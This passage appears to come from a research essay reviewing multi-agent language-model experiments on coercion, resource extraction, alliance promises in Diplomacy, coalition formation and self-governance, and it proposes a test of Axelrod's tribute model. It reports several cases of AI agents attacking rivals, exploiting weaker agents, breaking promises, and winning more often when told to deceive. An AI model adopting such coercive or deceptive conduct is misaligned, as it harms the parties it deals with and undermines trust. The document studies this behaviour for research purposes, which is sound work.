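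Threats between allies are closer to what happens inside a cluster. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) uses a game about Greenland in which a model playing the United States can coerce a weaker ally. The models usually didn't escalate. The highest escalation rate was 31.7%, for Kimi K2.6.

The wording of the instructions can matter as much as the incentives. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes trials with two agents that were running out of energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the prompt called the situation a game. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and usually shared. The percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests six trials per condition, too few for the exact rates to mean much.

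### Taking from the weak

A strong actor in the tribute model can take everything its neighbours have, and they will still harvest 20 the next year. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, studied extraction from a resource that can run out. Four agents share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Each can normally take up to $30 a round, and what they leave doubles, up to a maximum of $120. If they leave less than $12, the pool is gone for good. Each agent earns:

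payoff in a round = amount it takes ÷ 3 + amount everyone leaves ÷ 4

Borah compared four equal agents with three unequal versions. A "boss" chooses last, after seeing what the others took. A "king" also chooses last and can take everything that remains. In the third version, the king announces the size of the pool beforehand and may lie about it. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5, o3, o4-mini and Llama 3.3 each played every version five times. On average, they did worse than equals by these percentages:

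| | Runs that lasted 12 rounds | Rounds survived | Total payoff | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boss | 53.3% | 29.0% | 32.3% | 31.8% |
| King | 76.7% | 61.6% | 68.4% | 54.3% |
| King who can lie | 86.7% | 67.4% | 73.0% | 60.7% |

The kings usually hurt themselves too by taking so much. If the other three agents leave $90, a king that takes it all earns 30 and destroys the pool. A king that takes $30 earns 25, and the pool grows back to $120, so the king can earn 25 again in the next round. GPT-4o-mini's kings took 96% of what remained, and the pool lasted one round. Yet in a separate test the same model correctly answered every question about how much an agent could sustainably take.

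When GPT-4o was king, it took about 30% of what remained, and the pool survived in all five runs. GPT-5 preserved the pool in every run as a boss but in none as a king.

Borah's experiment shows that a strong agent will often exploit weak ones. But the weaker agents could not talk, punish the king or form coalitions, so the experiment can't show whether they would unite against the strong agent or, as Axelrod assumed, become more willing to support it.

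### Protection in return for obedience

An older experiment comes closer to Axelrod's "pay or else". *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. Nine agents could farm, trade, or rob each other of food and land. A target could resist or concede. If it conceded, the robber could take its food or land from then on but was expected to protect it from others. The title refers to *Leviathan*, in which Thomas Hobbes argued that people would submit to a sovereign to escape a war of all against all.

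In each of the four standard runs, every agent came under a single ruler. This took 21 days in the run that Dai and colleagues described in detail. Over 85 runs, including some with altered settings, robberies fell from 39.1% of all actions before there was a single ruler to 3.7% afterwards, while farming and trade increased.

The rules made this apparent case of extortion producing a new political actor very likely. Concessions were permanent, whereas actors in the tribute model can leave a cluster. An agent that conceded also brought all its subordinates with it, so eight concessions were enough to put nine agents permanently under one ruler. Subordinates couldn't refuse to let their superior rob them, which guaranteed less resistance.

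The agents did choose whether to concede, but their choices were strange. Their instructions were to concede only if they were sure they would rarely win a fight. Yet differences in strength had little effect on who won. An agent one standard deviation below average in strength still had a 40% chance of beating one that was one standard deviation above. GPT-3.5 may have been responding more to the mentions of peace and protection in the prompt than to the chances of winning.

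Later experiments have used newer models but have not repeated this choice. Borah, for example, appointed the kings instead of letting the other agents submit to one.

### Promises of support

Allies in the tribute model join fights automatically, but language-model agents can promise help and then stay out. The board game Diplomacy is a good test of whether they keep such promises. Seven European powers negotiate, then move at the same time, and each can use its units to support another power's attack or defence.

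In 2022, Meta introduced two specially trained Diplomacy agents, Cicero for the full game and Diplodocus for a version without messages. According to an expert cited in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Diplodocus, playing Germany, went "all-in" on one alliance from its opening moves. The expert found this too risky to copy in full.

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, have since built software that lets ordinary language models play the full game without special training. They also checked how often Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2 and Mistral Small kept their promises when playing France, using eight games for each model. GPT-4o identified the promises and compared them with France's next moves:

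| Promise | Share broken, by model |
|---|---|
| To stay neutral | 10% to 30% |
| Not to attack | 19% to 49% |
| To attack together | 60% to 78% |
| To support another power's units | 66% to 76% |

The models kept promises to stay out of a fight much more often than promises to join one. Some of the broken promises were probably mistakes, since Duffy and colleagues counted any failure to act as a broken promise and found that the models often gave invalid support orders. Even so, Axelrod's assumption that support is automatic looks doubtful for these models.

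For most of the AI models, gaining territory also usually meant much worse relations with the other powers. In the tribute model, by contrast, an actor that grows by collecting tribute gains supporters.

OpenAI's o3 was better at staying on good terms while building a large army, but its friendships may have limited its score. It outscored Kimi K2 by 3.1 points in games without messages but by only 0.65 in games with them. Duffy and colleagues suggest that strong relationships made o3 reluctant to take land from its allies.

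In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed a simpler game of conquest, similar to Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each tries to be the first to control two secretly assigned regions. They can make private deals, which nobody enforces, and send troops to support an opponent. O'Neill and colleagues ran over 1,100 games with six models from the Gemini, GPT and Grok families, including 82 in which a human played against three AI agents.

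The AI agents kept 70.2% of their agreements and the humans kept 65.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. These agreements included non-aggression pacts and intelligence sharing, so these rates aren't directly comparable with the rates for support in Diplomacy. The AI agents promised support about six times as often as the humans did, making 0.38 promises per deal compared with 0.06.

Sticking to one partner did not pay. O'Neill and colleagues changed the instructions for one agent at a time and measured how often it won:

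| Instructions | Games won |
|---|---|
| Standard | 22.2% |
| No negotiation | 12.3% |
| Deal with only one opponent | 16.7% |
| Use deception when necessary | 32.7% |

In Axelrod's runs, by contrast, two neighbours that started with a small commitment to each other tended to prosper. The difference probably arises because only one player can win this game, so every alliance has to break down eventually, whereas several actors in the tribute model can grow rich together.

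### Joining and leaving groups

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, studied coalitions without any fighting. They used a hedonic game, in which each agent cares only about who is in its own group and not about how everyone else is grouped. Their six agents, two each from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, formed groups to answer questions. Larger groups had a wider range of skills but were harder to coordinate:

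value per member = (skill − 0.15 × size^1.3) ÷ size

To calculate a group's skill, Guo and colleagues took the best score of any member in mathematics, facts and logic, and averaged the three. In each round, one agent could change groups. A grouping was stable if no agent wanted to move to another group or be alone. Each condition had 400 episodes of up to 30 rounds:

| How the agents chose | Stable groupings |
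|---|---|
| Random assignment | 28.3% |
| Direct question | 41.8% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% |
| Guided comparison of skills and coordination costs | 73.2% |

Guo and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to consistency. When asked again, agents repeated their answer 64% of the time with a direct question and 86% of the time under the guided method. Inconsistent agents can keep joining and leaving the same group. Axelrod's actors never have this problem, because the same commitments and wealths always lead to the same choice.

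By Guo and colleagues' own formula, however, every agent does best alone. The first GPT-4 agent is worth 0.57 by itself but gets at most 0.19 in a pair, and larger groups are worse. The only stable grouping should therefore be all six agents on their own. Yet in one episode that Guo and colleagues describe as stable, an agent that was alone joined two others. Guo and colleagues measured stability by asking the agents what they preferred, so the results show how often the agents were content with their groups, which may differ from how often those groups served their interests.

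A hedonic game also leaves out the danger from other groups, which is the main reason to join a cluster in the tribute model. An actor in that model benefits from partners partly because its neighbours have partners too. Guo and colleagues' episodes were independent, so agents could not become loyal to each other over time.

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) does include loyalty. Seven small language models compete for a limited resource. Each gains loyalty to its "tribe" based on their shared performance, and defects if its loyalty falls too low. But the researchers programmed this mechanism, just as Axelrod programmed commitment, so the experiment explores the effects of loyalty rather than whether language models would develop it.

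### Hundreds of agents

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies as computer code. They told each model to be either collective or selfish. The strategies played three games of 20 rounds in groups of 4 to 256. In a further simulation with groups of 4 or 64, 512 users tended to copy the model and attitude of users who earned more. These are the results after about 2,000 generations, with welfare measured from 0% for the worst possible outcome to 100% for the best:

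| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for a public good | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Sharing a natural resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

In the public-good game, part of the effect comes from the payoffs. A player that gives up 1 unit adds 2 to a pot that everyone shares equally. The player gets back 0.5 units in a group of 4 but only 0.03 in a group of 64, so its net loss is almost twice as large in the larger group.

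The strategies could depend on how many others had cooperated in the last round, but not on which ones. They could not help or punish particular players, so no smaller group could form within the larger one. Willis and colleagues suggest reputations and communication as possible remedies. Either might also allow something like Axelrod's clusters to form.

### Does the past change later support?

Axelrod's most distinctive assumption is that a payment or a shared fight makes two actors more willing to support each other later. None of these experiments tests it directly, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

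Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, found that some models barely respond to how others behave. In their game, each of six players starts with 40 units and decides in each of ten rounds whether to pay 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool. If the pool holds less than 120 at the end, the players may lose everything they have kept. Players see one another's contributions. Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which they chose as models that companies might deploy in large numbers.

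Four of the five models contributed about an equal share whenever there was any risk of loss. Four also contributed when there was no risk. In some games, the other five players followed a script and never contributed, so the target could not be reached. Giving nothing was then the best choice, but no model did so consistently. An actor this unresponsive might help a former attacker as readily as an old ally. However, the players contributed to a common pool and could not choose whom to help, so a model might still favour particular partners if it had the chance.

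In *Artificial Leviathan*, agents that remembered more events came under one ruler sooner, with a moderate correlation of −0.38 between memory and time. Agents that remembered only the latest events took more than 90 days on average. But agents may have been learning from lost fights that they were weak, which would lead them to submit without making them loyal.

Lee and colleagues point out that agents in large social simulations seldom have their own objectives, and that competing agents are usually studied in small, tightly constrained settings. A test of Axelrod's mechanism needs competing agents that interact for long enough to build a shared history.

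### Groups that govern themselves

It is also unclear whether groups of AI agents would meet Axelrod's criteria of control over members, collective action and recognition by outsiders. The best evidence on control comes from Rehm's *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), in which five agents share a fishery for up to 12 rounds. The agents propose laws as computer code and vote on them, and the program enforces those that pass. Rehm tested eight models from the Claude, GPT, Mistral and Qwen families, running each five times in every main condition.

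When fish were plentiful, the share of runs that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75% with self-government, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When there were too few fish for all five, only 2.5% of self-governing groups succeeded. Agents often proposed expelling someone, which could have saved the rest, but then voted against it. Laws whose preview named a victim made up 16.9% of proposals, and only 1.6% of them passed, compared with 35.4% of limits on catches.

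The agents' reluctance depended on how the choice was presented. Rehm had agents vote repeatedly on versions of the same law. They passed it 8% of the time when the preview named the agent the law would remove, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen later and the preview showed no victim.

These groups were much more like single political actors than Axelrod's clusters are, in that they had votes, binding laws and a treasury. But Rehm supplied the institutions and the program enforced the laws, so members had no chance to disobey. There was also only one group, so nobody could observe a joint foreign policy or recognition by outsiders.

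### An experiment to test Axelrod's mechanism

A direct test would keep Axelrod's circle of ten actors, with the same starting wealths, harvest, tribute and damage, but put a language-model agent in each place. The program would not store commitments. Each turn would go as follows:

1. The active agent sees everyone's wealth and a record of past events, then demands tribute from another agent or passes.
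2. Every bystander chooses a side or stays neutral. If it joins, it decides what share of its wealth to risk.
3. The program removes any ally that isn't connected to its side by an unbroken chain of neighbours.
4. The target sees the strength of both sides, then pays or fights.

The bystanders' choices in step 2 replace the model's commitment variable, so the experimenter can observe commitment instead of assuming it. In Axelrod's population 2, two clusters formed within 50 years, or 150 turns. Each turn involves up to ten agents, so a run of that length would need at most 1,500 decisions.

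The instructions should tell each agent to maximise its own wealth, without mentioning groups or empires. The agents should not know when the run will end, because knowing this led to war in every one of Chupilkin's games. Some runs should use different wording, because calling the situation a game greatly changed GPT-4o's behaviour. Others should mix several models, because Huynh and colleagues showed that copies of one model can appear to cooperate when they are only following a fixed habit.

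To test whether paying tribute creates support, the experimenter would pause a run just after a payment and make two copies. The record would show in one copy that actor 4 paid actor 5 under threat, and in the other that the program moved the same sum from actor 4 to actor 5 by chance. A third actor then attacks actor 5, and the experimenter compares how much actor 4 contributes in each copy. Each actor has the same wealth in both copies, so any consistent difference must come from the recorded history. A similar comparison could test the effect of fighting on the same side. Duffy and colleagues already use this kind of replay, repeating a single moment of a Diplomacy game 30 to 120 times.

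Axelrod's rule predicts that actor 4 will contribute 10 percentage points more of its wealth after a real payment. If contributions typically vary by about 30 points, the experimenter would need roughly 140 replays of each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. The replays should come from many different runs, because a single moment might be unusual. If actor 4 contributed less after a real payment, that would suggest resentment.

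A second comparison would test whether past dealings between particular agents produce clusters. A set of agents would count as a cluster if each regularly risked at least half its wealth for every other member. In half the runs, the program would shuffle the names in the record every year, so that agents would know what happened but not who did it. If clusters were just as common in those runs, past dealings between particular agents could not be the cause.

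Any clusters that did form would then face Axelrod's criteria:

| Criterion | What to measure | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little rebellion | Attacks on the strongest member and refusals to pay it | Members rarely resist, even when they could find enough allies | Members obey only when they are too weak to resist |
| No independent foreign policy | Demands on outsiders that other members decline to support | These are rare | Members make them as often as unattached agents do |
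| The strong protect the weak | Share of its wealth that the strongest member risks for a poor one | At least half, even if its own income is safe | It helps only to protect its income |
| Joint foreign policy | How often members take the same side against outsiders | More often than their current wealth and location would predict | No more often than that |
| Recognition by others | Whether outsiders expect a member they have never fought to get help | They learn this from how the cluster defended other members | They judge each member only by its own record |

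The experimenter should decide in advance what counts as rare.

The agents might also form lasting groups for reasons unrelated to tribute. They could, for example, join whichever side is weaker to stop anyone from becoming dominant, or always support their neighbours. If they could exchange messages, they might agree to form an alliance in the first year. Clusters that formed in these ways could still meet all the criteria, but they would be evidence against extortion as the cause.
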